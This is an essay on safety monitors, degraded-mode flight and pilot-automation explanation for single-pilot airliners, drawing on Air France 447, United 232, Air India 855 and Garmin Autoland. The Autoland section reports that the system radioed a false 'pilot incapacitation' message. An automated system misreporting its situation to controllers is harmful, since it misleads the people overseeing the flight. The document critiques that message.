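A monitor with perfect rules and accurate sensors can still apply the wrong rule if it has the wrong phase of flight. Alves and colleagues give the example of Emirates flight 521, which crashed on 3 August 2016 during an aborted landing. They mention speculation that one part of the automation treated the aircraft as airborne, so the landing gear retracted, while another treated it as still on the ground and blocked the go-around mode, which would have commanded the power to climb. The aircraft hit the ground with its wheels up. This speculation illustrates the problem but does not establish the cause of the accident.

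According to that account, each part followed a sensible rule for the situation it had identified. A monitor that used each part's assessment would have found no violation, because the gear may be retracted in flight and low power is normal on the ground. A monitor with one assessment for the whole aircraft would have detected a violation whether it treated the aircraft as airborne or on the ground, since the lack of power breaks a rule in the air and retracting the gear breaks one on the ground.

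The right response still depends on which assessment is correct, because an aircraft climbing away needs power and one rolling along the runway may need its brakes. If a monitor wrongly treated the aircraft as on the ground during a normal go-around, it would warn against raising the gear when the pilot has little attention to spare.

Alves and colleagues want the automated crew member to give the systems below it one trustworthy assessment of the situation. They also require the monitor to assess the situation independently. If the two assessments conflicted, that would be a reason for an alarm but would not show which one was right. Rushby says the assessment has to be unequivocal, which is hardest during a brief touchdown or a go-around, when the situation is changing quickly.

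### How reliable the monitor must be

Alves and colleagues express the risk of a monitored aircraft as the sum of two terms:

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁ × (F_A × P_M1) + *c*₂ × P_M2

F_A is the probability per hour that the aircraft, including its pilot and automation, gets into a dangerous condition. P_M1 is the probability that the monitor misses the condition, and *c*₁ is the cost of a miss. P_M2 is the probability per hour of a false alarm, and *c*₂ is the cost of one.

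They treat a missed danger as potentially catastrophic, so F_A × P_M1 must be about 10⁻⁹ per hour. They say current aircraft achieve this, partly because two pilots correct problems. An aircraft with one pilot and an automated crew member might do better in some situations and worse in others, and the monitor has to make up any shortfall. They suggest a P_M1 of no more than 0.1 but admit they are "plucking a number from the air". By the two-channel result, 90% confidence that the monitor is perfect would be enough to meet that limit.

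This means the rest of the aircraft must provide most of the safety. If P_M1 is 0.1, F_A must be no more than 10⁻⁸, or one dangerous condition in 100 million hours, without the monitor's help. Present aircraft probably do not achieve 10⁻⁹, or about one catastrophic accident in a billion flight hours, if pilots' errors count, as they do in this formula. Widely used airliners have had catastrophic accidents far more often than that. The target therefore seems to require one pilot and an automated crew member to be safer than two pilots are now, even without the monitor.

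Alves and colleagues allow one false alarm per aircraft per year and convert this to a P_M2 of roughly 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one false alarm in 10,000 flight hours. A year has only 8,760 hours, and an airliner that flies nine hours a day covers about 3,300 of them, so one false alarm a year would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The 10⁻⁴ target is about three times as strict and allows one false alarm per aircraft every three years. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year would experience one about every 11 years.

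Almost every alarm would nonetheless be false. With F_A at 10⁻⁸, a monitor that detects 90% of dangerous conditions would produce 9 × 10⁻⁹ true alarms per hour and 10⁻⁴ false ones, or about 11,000 false alarms for each true one. Most pilots would never experience a true alarm. Alves and colleagues recognize that pilots may then ignore a real warning, so they treat even a false alarm that the pilot can override as fairly serious.

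The ratio changes if the monitor also reports lesser errors, such as a descent below the charted altitude that the crew still has time to correct. Suppose such errors occur once in 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 90% of them. Pilots would then get nine true alarms for every false one and would have good reason to take an alarm seriously. A useful monitor therefore has to detect lesser errors as well as imminent disasters.

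The formula also implies a limit on the harm from false alarms. At the target values, the monitor prevents 9 × 10⁻⁹ catastrophes and causes 10⁻⁴ false alarms per hour. Ignoring lesser errors, it reduces the total risk only if fewer than one false alarm in about 11,000 leads to a catastrophe. This is plausible for a warning that the pilot can check and dismiss. It is harder to justify if the monitor can also intervene, as Alves and colleagues suggest it could, by issuing commands that keep the aircraft within much tighter limits.

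A false alarm can cause harm during an emergency. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major loss of control. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which the display software treated as implausible, triggering a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. Rushby says this jeopardized the recovery.

A more cautious monitor misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so meeting both targets at once is, as Alves and colleagues put it, demanding.

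### Turning rules of flight into logic

Regulators write their rules for people, so someone has to translate them into a form that software can check. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, compare several formal languages for this purpose. They sort the properties to be monitored into five levels, from single components to the rules for the whole operation:

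| Level | Example of a property |
|---|---|
| Item | The laser sensor produces a value every second. |
| System | Measured acceleration over the last second matches the change in speed. |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a response within one second. |
| Mission | The aircraft passes waypoints A and B, in that order, before reaching G. |
| Operation | There is always an emergency landing site within one kilometre. |

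A pervasive monitor would mainly need the upper levels, but it would use the lower ones to decide which data to trust.

Engineers have put some flight rules into this form. R2U2, the monitor in the runway-centreline study, originally served a NASA experimental electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. Its requirements came from NASA and FAA documents and ranged from limits on single values to flight rules. One rule was that the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a command to take off:

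□((command = takeoff) → ◇[0,40] (altitude ≥ 600))

The square means "always", and the diamond with its interval means "at some point in the next 40 seconds".

RTLola, another language, treats incoming data as streams and calculates new streams from them. It can average the altitude over each second and raise an alarm if the average changes by more than five metres from one second to the next. Before the flight, its tools can calculate from a specification how much memory the monitor will need. This is useful for certification because a monitor that runs out of memory could stop working. Some rules, however, have no fixed memory limit. For example, a rule that starts a separate timer for every new waypoint needs more memory as waypoints are added, and the number of waypoints may be unknown in advance.

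Schirmer and colleagues argue that such languages are easier to read and less prone to error than ordinary code. Their example is a rule that the altitude must rise for at least three readings within a second of a command to climb. The rule takes six lines in RTLola and 41 in their handwritten code. The handwritten code also seems to contain an error, because it overwrites its record of the climb at every reading. An aircraft that climbed and then levelled off before the second was over would set off a false alarm.

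People can still make errors when they translate a rule into a formal language. Schirmer and colleagues formalize the rule about emergency landing sites in a language for spatial statements, but their formula uses a distance of 200 metres instead of the rule's one kilometre. An aircraft 500 metres from a landing site would obey the rule and still set off the alarm. RTLola's tools can generate code together with a proof that it matches the specification, but the proof would not reveal a wrong distance in the specification, so someone has to compare each formula with the original rule.

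These examples are illustrative, and Schirmer and colleagues do not measure how often translated rules miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They acknowledge that no single language covers every type of property, that most of the tools are academic and that few engineers learn to use them.

Alves and colleagues favour answer-set programming, in which a person writes facts and rules and a program finds the conclusions consistent with all of them. It suits rules with exceptions, such as "the gear is up above 5,000 feet, except in an emergency". They call the approach promising but say that encoding the rules would be a research project in its own right. They also cite work by Webster and others, who checked an implementation against the British rules of flight before operation. This work shows that at least some air rules can be written in logic, but a check before the flight does not have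 to deal with faulty sensors or an uncertain situation.

### Whether the monitor can be both broad and simple

Expert systems used large collections of handwritten rules to reproduce the judgement of specialists. Rushby warns designers of pervasive monitors in his talk to remember the experience with these systems, and he notes in his 2008 paper that those built to diagnose faults in machines proved fragile. Engineers turned instead to models of how a machine's parts work, from which software could infer the cause of a fault.

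A monitor has an easier task than an expert system because it only needs to recognize that something is unsafe, not find the cause. Rushby also speculates that designers could divide much of the model into small, independent monitors for subjects such as the radios or the landing gear. But exceptions make the model harder to divide, because a single one, such as an engine failure, can change the acceptable speed, height, route and use of the landing gear all at once. Ten phases of flight and ten nonstandard procedures, with at most two procedures in progress at a time, give 560 combinations. Most rules will not depend on all of them, but someone has to work out which combinations matter for each rule.

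This threatens the main argument for the monitor, that a simple program can justify high confidence. Alves and colleagues call it a "daunting challenge" to design a monitor that handles all critical situations but is simple enough to verify. They advise starting with "baby steps", with a small monitor whose first rules come from legal or policy documents.

Starting small makes the monitor easier to verify but costs much of its benefit. Suppose that the first rules cover half of the dangerous conditions, weighted by how often they occur, and that experts are 90% confident that the monitor works perfectly for that half. It misses everything in the other half, so the cautious value of P_M1 is

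0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55

F_A would then have to be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ or less to reach 10⁻⁹, which is hardly easier than meeting the target without a monitor. A small monitor could therefore be useful in a cockpit with two pilots, but it would do little to justify removing one of them.

The monitor's false-alarm rate, at least, would be practical to measure. If it raised no false alarms in 30,000 flight hours, engineers could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 10⁻⁴ per hour. A hundred airliners flying nine hours a day would log those hours in about 33 days. The monitor could run silently on these flights, or engineers could apply its rules to recorded flight data. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have already searched such data for signs that an aircraft is about to fly too fast or too slowly. The result would apply to flights with two pilots, and a pilot flying alone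 might behave differently.

Missed dangers are much harder to measure, because dangerous conditions are rare in ordinary flight and a simulator contains only those somebody has thought of. The same limits apply to testing the automated crew member.

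## Continuing to fly after design assumptions fail

After a monitor detects that a flight has left the conditions the system's designers assumed, the aircraft still has to stay in the air. If no assured backup is available, the automated crew member must fly with whatever still works. The ARIAS requirement "Never give up" covers this situation, and Alves and colleagues suspect that assuring continued operation may be the hardest challenge. Handing control back to the pilot would be worse than it is with today's autopilots, because the pilot would know less about the tasks the system had been handling.

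### Terms for partial failure

Airliners measure airspeed with pitot tubes, which face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Suppose an aircraft with three tubes flies into ice. If one tube freezes, the computers can compare the three readings, discard the odd one and carry on as before. The system is fail-operational for one blocked tube. If two freeze, the three readings may all differ, and the computers can't tell which is right. An autopilot that disconnects at this point is fail-stop. If the two tubes freeze in the same way, their matching readings may outvote the correct one, and the system may carry on with the wrong airspeed.

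A system is fail-safe if its failure leaves it in a safe condition. A train that brakes automatically when a fault occurs is fail-safe because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so an autopilot that disconnects is fail-safe only if somebody takes over.

Graceful degradation means losing performance step by step. If two pitot tubes freeze, the system might estimate airspeed from other sensors and keep larger safety margins. "Never give up" goes further and requires the system to keep flying even when none of the remaining options is known to be safe.

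One aircraft can combine several of these responses. When an Air France Airbus lost its airspeed data in 2009, the autopilot stopped, but the flight controls degraded gracefully from "normal law" to "alternate law". The pilots had to start flying by hand with controls that still worked but no longer prevented them from stalling the aircraft.

### Air France flight 447

The aircraft was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators, BEA, gives a timed account. At about 2:00 a.m. universal time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. Two first officers stayed at the controls, flying at 35,000 feet in cloud and some turbulence.

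At 2:10:05, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying took over, made large control movements to stop the aircraft rolling, and raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 within ten seconds. The pilot monitoring noticed that the speed readings were lost and that the aircraft was climbing, and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

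The left display was correct again after 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft had lost about 50 knots in the climb. At 2:10:51, the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep for it to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

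The captain came back at about 2:11:42, some 50 seconds after his colleagues first called him. Within seconds the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The recorded speeds then became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

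The automation had detected the problem but responded only by disconnecting. Pilots were supposed to hold a set pitch (the angle of the nose) and thrust, then look up more precise values in a table. All three pilots in this crew had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. Other crews had the same difficulty. BEA compared crew reports from 17 similar events and found that crews rarely called for the procedure and that many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation.

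All three displayed airspeeds agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. An automated crew member that held a sensible pitch and thrust for that minute might have prevented the accident, though it would also have had to stop the roll and cope with the turbulence. The timing also matters for reduced-crew operations, because a colleague who was awake enough to return in under a minute still arrived too late. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would have been at the controls during that time instead of two.

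### A ladder of fallbacks

Alves and colleagues suggest that an automated crew member without airspeed data should estimate it from other sensors and recent readings, and fall back on fixed pitch and thrust if that fails. Each successive option requires less information, but engineers can guarantee less about the result.

One estimate comes from the angle of attack. In steady level flight, the lift of the wings equals the weight of the aircraft:

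*W* = ½*ρV*²*SC*_L, so *V* = √(2*W*/(*ρSC*_L))

Here, *W* is the weight, *ρ* the air density, *V* the airspeed, *S* the wing area and *C*_L the lift coefficient. The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack, and engineers measure it in flight tests. If the value used for *C*_L is 10% too high, the estimated speed is about 5% too low, or about 13 knots at 275 knots. Ice on the wing changes *C*_L, and turbulence disturbs the balance between lift and weight, so the error grows in the weather that blocks pitot tubes. Boeing's 787 can already show pilots a speed based on the angle of attack, and Airbus offers a similar backup display.

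Another estimate uses satellite navigation, which measures speed over the ground. Suppose the last good readings were an airspeed of 470 knots and a ground speed of 450, which implies a headwind of 20 knots. If the ground speed later falls to 440 knots, the system adds the old headwind and estimates an airspeed of 460. If the headwind has disappeared, the true airspeed is 440 knots and the estimate is 20 knots too high. The aircraft could be flying too slowly without the system detecting it. The old wind estimate becomes less reliable with every minute, especially near storms.

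The last step needs no airspeed measurement. At a given weight and height, a given pitch and thrust correspond to one steady speed, and the system can measure pitch with gyroscopes. But an aircraft takes time to settle at that speed, and gusts keep disturbing it. At cruising height, the speed below which the wing stalls is only slightly lower than the speed above which the airflow makes the aircraft shake.

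| Fallback | What it needs | What engineers can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the pitot tubes | Enough working tubes to identify a bad one | Normal certified performance |
| Estimate from angle of attack | Working angle-of-attack sensors, known weight, clean wings | A tested range of error in fairly steady flight |
| Estimate from ground speed | Satellite navigation and a recent wind reading | An error about as large as the change in the wind, which is unknown |
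| Hold pitch and thrust | Gyroscopes and engine sensors | A good chance of staying in control in smooth air, but no guaranteed speed |

The fallback steps have to be independent of one another. On flight 447, the stall warning, which relies on the angle of attack, stopped when the measured speeds became invalid. If the software that estimates airspeed also rejected the angle of attack when the measured speeds were invalid, the system would lose its first fallback estimate at the same time as the pitot measurements.

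The system also needs a rule for returning to a less degraded mode. On flight 447, the left airspeed display recovered about 30 seconds before the standby instrument, so during that time one reading was right and the other was wrong. An airspeed estimate accurate to within 20 or 30 knots would be too crude for normal flight but good enough to identify the correct reading.

### Steering with the engines

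In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces, so they steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. An instructor pilot travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles. The aircraft broke up while landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Alves and colleagues use this flight as an example of when an automated crew member would have to fly beyond anything certified.

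Extra thrust on one side turns the nose the other way. The aircraft then slips sideways, and the shape of its wings makes it bank and turn. Changing the thrust on both sides together makes it climb or descend. In NASA's tests, pilots working the throttles by hand could hold their direction and flight path to within 2 to 4 degrees, which is enough to stay in the air but not to land reliably. An aircraft 2 degrees off course for the last nautical mile ends up about 210 feet to one side, more than the width of most runways.

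The vertical path is harder still. Tech Briefs identifies the "weak link" as the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which the aircraft repeatedly exchanges height for speed. A standard approximation for the length of one cycle is

*T* ≈ √2 × π*V*/*g*

At an approach speed of 150 knots (77 metres per second), one oscillation takes about 35 seconds. Jet engines take several seconds to respond, so a pilot who adds thrust because the aircraft is sinking may get most of that thrust after the aircraft has started to rise again. The correction then makes the oscillation larger.

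NASA's solution was a "propulsion-controlled aircraft" system, in which a computer works the throttles. The pilot selects a flight path, and the computer continually compares it with the actual path and adjusts the engines. NASA first tried the system on an F-15 fighter in 1993. With the control surfaces locked, it recovered the aircraft from a severe upset and guided it through descent and landing, according to *Flight testing a propulsion-controlled aircraft emergency flight control system*.

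On 29 August 1995, NASA test pilot Gordon Fullerton used the system to land an MD-11 airliner twice. NASA's *MD-11 Propulsion Controlled Aircraft* describes these as the first landings of a transport aircraft under engine power only. Warwick reported that Fullerton used the autopilot's vertical-speed knob to change the thrust of the engines together and its heading knob to change the balance between them. Burcham, Maine and colleagues concluded in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (1996) that the system could bring an airliner with no working flight controls to an airport and land it safely. The system needed only new software in the aircraft's existing computers, and the flight tests took 25 hours.

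NASA later developed cheaper versions that work through an aircraft's existing automatic throttle and need no change to the engine computers. Pilots made about 50 landings with one of them in a Boeing 747 simulator, according to an undated NASA fact sheet. Interest revived after a missile hit a DHL cargo Airbus over Baghdad in November 2003. The crew landed using only the throttles, so a manual landing is possible. But more than 1,000 people died in earlier accidents of this kind, according to Defense Daily's *System Enables Safe Landings With Total Failure of Normal Flight Controls*. Even so, the system has not entered airline service.

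The tests simulated a loss of control in undamaged aircraft, whereas an exploding engine or a missile may also bend a wing or jam a control surface to one side. The system needs working engines on both sides, and a pilot still chose the airport and the path. Two successful landings with an expert test pilot are also weak evidence of how often the system would work in bad weather.

Still, the ARIAS report by Alves and colleagues says that an aircraft in this state could use an adaptive controller, but that nobody could certify it as safe. NASA's results weaken the claim about certification, because its engineers worked on this failure in advance and tested their solution in flight. Their evidence falls far short of what certification requires, but it is much better than none. A situation may therefore seem impossible to certify mainly because nobody has yet studied it and tested a solution.

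### When adaptation makes a failure worse

Relying on an adaptive controller to handle failures that nobody has worked on is risky, even though the controller adjusts its own settings to the way the aircraft responds. In the X-15 accident of November 1967, which killed the pilot Michael Adams, the rocket plane's adaptive control behaved badly after one control surface had lost 80% of its effect, as described earlier.

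A simplified example, not a reconstruction of the accident, shows how this can happen. The X-15 had a movable surface on each side of its tail. The two moved together to pitch the nose up or down and in opposite directions to roll. If the right surface has only 20% of its normal effect, moving both together produces 60% of the normal pitching force. A controller that detects the weak response may restore the pitching force by multiplying its commands by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. But the left surface is still five times as effective as the right, so every pitch command also rolls the aircraft, and the larger commands increase this unwanted roll by two-thirds. They also bring the surfaces closer to their travel limits.

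The controller in the example would have worked well if both surfaces had weakened equally. Adaptation replaces the assumption that the aircraft is healthy with an assumption about how it may fail, and the new assumption can also be wrong. NASA's thrust system avoided this problem because its designers knew which failure they were dealing with. Such a system does not help with other failures, so a designer needs a separate solution for each one or must accept the risk of adaptation as a last resort.

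### Relaxing certification

Alves and colleagues would accept weaker evidence in these situations but still require the argument to consider everything that could go wrong. A rough airspeed estimate could therefore be acceptable, but not an argument that overlooked, say, ice on the wings.

Engine control offers a partial precedent, since certification guidelines allow electronic engine controllers to operate for a limited time with known faults. This is justified by long experience with the equipment, and each controller affects only one engine. An automated crew member has no such record and affects the whole aircraft, so the precedent supports relaxing the rules in principle but provides no evidence about how far to relax them.

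Engineers can realistically meet the duty to consider every hazard when the failure is known. Flight 447 alone suggests several hazards of falling back to fixed pitch and thrust. The aircraft may already be climbing when the mode begins, the airspeed readings may recover at different times, and the pilot may disable part of the protection. According to Alves and colleagues, the pilot flying on that flight disabled the automation's thrust lock. Engineers could identify such hazards in advance and test for each.

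The duty is harder to apply to a failure that nobody expected. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems so that losing all of them would be extremely unlikely. An argument that relied on this would have seemed complete until one engine failure disabled all three. Once a design assumption has failed, there is reason to doubt that designers considered everything. It would be more realistic to ask them what the aircraft would do if each major assumption failed for any reason, including reasons they cannot think of. They could then plan for the loss of all hydraulics without having to foresee the engine failure that caused it.

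Rushby calls the two dangers of relaxed rules a "getout" (an excuse for weak design) and a "trap" (accidental entry into the emergency mode).

A numerical limit could help with the excuse. Let *q* be the probability per flight hour that the aircraft enters the degraded state, and *d* the probability that it then crashes. To keep to the usual target for catastrophes,

*q* × *d* ≤ 10⁻⁹

If the state occurs once in ten million hours, *d* can be as high as one in 100, and fairly weak evidence may be enough. If it occurs once in 100,000 hours, *d* must be no more than one in 10,000, and the manufacturer needs strong evidence again. A relaxed standard is therefore acceptable only if the manufacturer can show that the state is rare.

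By this test, the main ARIAS example hardly qualifies. The 17 similar events that BEA examined suggest that losing airspeed data at cruising altitude was a recurring problem. Manufacturers should have to solve it by ordinary means, such as better pitot tubes and an independent speed estimate. "Never give up" should apply only when those measures also fail.

Alves and colleagues would rely on the pervasive monitor to prevent accidental entry by checking whether the aircraft is really in trouble. But a monitor that uses the same blocked pitot tubes may be unable to distinguish a dangerous speed from a false reading. Descending the ladder one step at a time would reduce the harm from a mistake, because a healthy aircraft that wrongly switches to estimated airspeed can keep flying almost normally. Wrongly switching to steering by engine thrust would be far more dangerous, so the system should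 first require direct evidence that the control surfaces no longer respond.

### Landing soon, with the status of an emergency

Once the aircraft is in such a state, Alves and colleagues want its goal to change from completing the flight to landing as soon as possible. One reason is that a longer flight allows more time for another failure. If the chance of a further failure that the aircraft could not survive is 1 in 1,000 per hour, flying on for six hours carries a risk of about 0.6%, while landing within 40 minutes reduces it to about 0.07%. The aircraft also has fewer fallbacks left, so the same fault is more dangerous than before.

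When airspeed data are lost, a sensible order would be to stabilize the aircraft, see whether the data return, and then choose an airport with a long runway and good weather, rather than head for the nearest runway at once. Flight 447 was over the middle of the Atlantic, and its airspeed data came back within about a minute. Landing without reliable airspeed is also harder than cruising without it. With a fire on board, a short runway nearby may be the better choice. Rushby adds that the worst cases may need some notion of ethics, and compares them to the philosophers' trolley problem. For example, an aircraft that cannot reach any airport might have to choose between a road and a river.

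Alves and colleagues also want controllers to treat the aircraft as if a human pilot had declared an emergency, giving it priority for landing and keeping other traffic away. An aircraft without reliable data may not stay where controllers expect it. Flight 447 climbed about 3,000 feet above its assigned height, in airspace where aircraft may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and its crew never sent an emergency message. A system that declared the emergency automatically would alert controllers when the crew was too busy to call, provided its message was accurate.

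### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland, a system for small aircraft, already does some of this when a pilot becomes incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that it was first certified in May 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600. It is now available on more than 15 models, including two twin-engine jets added in 2026. More than 2,500 aircraft have the system, nearly 250 of them as retrofits.

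A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot does nothing for a certain time. If the cabin loses pressure, the aircraft makes an emergency descent to 15,000 feet, and then Autoland starts unless the pilots intervene.

Autoland then chooses an airport and plans a route that avoids high ground and bad weather. It broadcasts its plan on the emergency frequency and the airport's own frequency. Near the runway it lowers the flaps and landing gear, and after touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It tells the passengers how to leave the aircraft, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*.

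Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, describes a Beechcraft King Air B200 that had taken off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

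Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator says the pilots could have taken over but chose to leave the system engaged and watch it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

Autoland nonetheless announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. Another pilot heard someone in an oxygen mask report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, but the tower controller told other traffic that the King Air had no radio. The controller cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other aircraft. The false message did no apparent harm, since controllers would have given the aircraft priority either way. In another emergency, the same message might lead them to stop trying to reach a crew that had important information. A message that the system was flying and had received no input from the pilots would have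 been accurate.

AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA opened an investigation and the National Transportation Safety Board was considering one. Neither agency had released findings in the days after the landing, and the explanation of why the pilots left the system engaged still comes from the operator.

As of October 2026, this was still the only recorded activation outside tests and demonstrations (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is weak evidence of reliability. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, one success in one attempt would put the chance of success next time at only two in three. Garmin's tests and the certification process justify more confidence than that. The lack of other recorded activations is somewhat better evidence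 that the system does not often take over without cause, because frequent false activations would probably have made news by now. However, pilots can cancel an unwanted activation, so some may have gone unreported.

Autoland is fail-operational with respect to the pilot, meaning it can land the aircraft if the pilot cannot, but it offers much less if the aircraft itself is failing. It is designed to land an aircraft that still flies normally, not to steer with the engines after a hydraulic failure or work out why the cabin has lost pressure. The operator also described it as "binary (all-or-nothing)". The King Air's pilots could leave everything to Autoland or take everything back, but they could not let it fly while they chose the airport and handled the radio. An automated crew member would have to allow the work to be divided like this, because in many emergencies the remaining pilot can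 still help.

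## Explaining actions and resolving disagreement with the human pilot

When a pilot and an automated crew member share the work, each has to know what the other is doing and why. As part of crew resource management, Alves and colleagues expect the system to explain its actions and sometimes to convince a pilot that he or she is wrong, which is much harder.

### Transparency, justification and persuasion

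Alves and colleagues distinguish two things people often call "explanation". Transparency means showing how the algorithm computed its answer, including its learned parameters and the mathematics behind the choice. Justification means giving a reason as a human colleague would, in the form "I saw X in context Y, so I did Z." Persuasion goes further than either because it has to change a belief the listener already holds.

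Suppose the system turns left to avoid a thunderstorm. A transparent account might list scores for a dozen possible routes and the weights that produced them. A justification would be "There is a storm 30 miles ahead and the wind is carrying it to the right, so I am going left." The pilot can check both facts on the displays. If the pilot is already sure that the storm is moving left, the system may first have to find out why the pilot believes this.

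Pilots want to know what information a system has used, so Alves and colleagues go a little too far in saying that transparency interests developers but is of no use to the people who work with the system every day. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 32 airline pilots after an experiment with an assistant for choosing an alternate airport. Three wondered why the assistant recommended a particular airport and four asked how it weighted its criteria, but 17 asked what it took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Without this information, a pilot cannot tell what still needs checking.

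Some good decisions may have no justification that a person can follow. Alves and colleagues mention a winning move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. An expert said he had never seen a human play such a move. In a cockpit, a second opinion is of limited use if the pilot cannot check it. Designers may therefore have to accept slightly worse decisions so that pilots can follow the reasons for them.

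### When time is short

Each kind of explanation takes time. Suppose an aircraft is 500 feet above the ground and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, so it will hit the ground in 20 seconds. If the system needs eight seconds to explain the danger and the pilot needs five to take it in, only seven remain for the recovery. A short command such as "pull up" is better here, and pilots can obey it without an explanation because they learned the reason for it in training.

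Alves and colleagues add that a pilot in an emergency may not have time to consider an account of events very different from their own. They therefore want the system to tell the pilot throughout the flight how it assesses the situation, so that it has less to explain when something goes wrong. If the system's decisions are too fast or complex to follow, it should state its general aim, such as stabilizing the approach in unexpected wind shear.

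On Air France flight 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, which would have given an automated crew member time to say a sentence or two. If the pilot were having a seizure, the system would have to act first and explain afterwards.

### The pilot who already has the wrong idea

Alves and colleagues object that research on explainable AI typically treats the human as a "blank slate" who only needs to hear how the system reached its recommendation. In many accidents, they say, the pilot flying misjudges the situation and sticks to that judgment despite overwhelming evidence against it and the efforts of the rest of the crew. Rushby makes the same objection in his talk, and both sources cite Air India flight 855.

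The Boeing 747 left Bombay (now Mumbai) on the evening of 1 January 1978. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, failed and wrongly showed a bank to the right. He rolled the aircraft steeply to the left, and it crashed into the sea, killing all 213 people on board.

In the cockpit exchange that Alves and colleagues describe, the captain said that his indicator had "toppled", meaning that it had stopped working properly. The first officer's indicator correctly showed a steep bank to the left, which led him to say that his had toppled too. The flight engineer tried to direct the captain's attention to other instruments, but the captain did not consult them.

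A plain justification, such as "Roll right, because we are banked left", would have contradicted the captain's display, and the first officer had just called the instrument that supported it faulty. It would have been more useful to cite evidence that neither pilot had dismissed, such as the standby attitude indicator. However, the captain's remark suggests that he somewhat doubted his own instrument, so he may have been more confused than stubborn. He clearly needed more than a correct statement, but it is less clear that he had a fixed belief.

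In the 1994 crash at Nagoya, by contrast, the first officer accidentally selected go-around mode and pushed the column against it. He then tried engaging the autopilot, but the nose pitched up again and he disengaged it. "I am climbing because go-around mode is on" would have been a correct justification, but he also needed to know that pushing the column would not cancel the mode. He may simply have lacked that fact. If so, an explanation written for a neutral listener could have worked, provided that it covered how to exit the mode as well as the reason for the climb.

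A study by Bearman and others, which Alves and colleagues summarize, helps to separate such cases. It examined reports of breakdowns in communication on flights with two pilots, and sorted them into three types:

- **Informational.** The parties have different information, as when a pilot misses a call from air traffic control.
- **Evaluative.** They have the same information but judge it differently.
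- **Operational.** One party's actions or plans differ from what the other expects.

Evaluative disagreements were significantly harder to resolve than the others. A justification can settle an informational disagreement by supplying the missing fact, but it may help little with an evaluative one, because the pilot already has the fact and has drawn a different conclusion from it.

Removing the cause of a pilot's false belief is often better than arguing with the pilot. Alves and colleagues point out that flight 855 had several correct sources of attitude information, which automation could have used to compensate for the failure of the captain's instrument. If his display had shown the true bank, he would not have needed persuading. This approach depends on the automation correctly identifying the faulty source. If it replaced good data with bad, it would create a false belief.

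### Finding the belief behind the mistake

For cases where the false belief remains, Rushby proposes giving the system a "theory of mind", a psychological term for the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. The system would keep a model of the pilot's beliefs and run fault diagnosis on it to find an effective explanation. Just as ordinary fault diagnosis works back from symptoms to a broken component, the system would work back from the pilot's actions to the false belief behind them.

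Rushby gives only the outline of the idea. On flight 855, it might have worked like this:

1. The system works out from its own data that the aircraft is banked left, so a pilot who knew this would roll right.
2. It observes that the captain is rolling further left.
3. It searches for a belief that would make this action sensible, and finds "the aircraft is banked right".
4. It looks for the source of that belief and finds that the captain's display disagrees with the other attitude instruments.
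5. It picks a fact that contradicts the belief and that the captain can check at a glance: "Your display has failed. The standby shows left bank."
6. It watches what he does. If he keeps rolling left, it tries another explanation or, if there is no time left, acts.

The third step is the hardest because several beliefs can lead to the same action. One hypothesis about flight 447 is that the pilot pulled the nose up because he was relying on the aircraft's automatic stall protection, which was no longer active. Alves and colleagues say it is unclear whether he did not know that the aircraft was in alternate law, or knew but did not realize that this removed the protection. People who have studied the accident for years cannot settle this, so an automated system could hardly have done so in 46 seconds.

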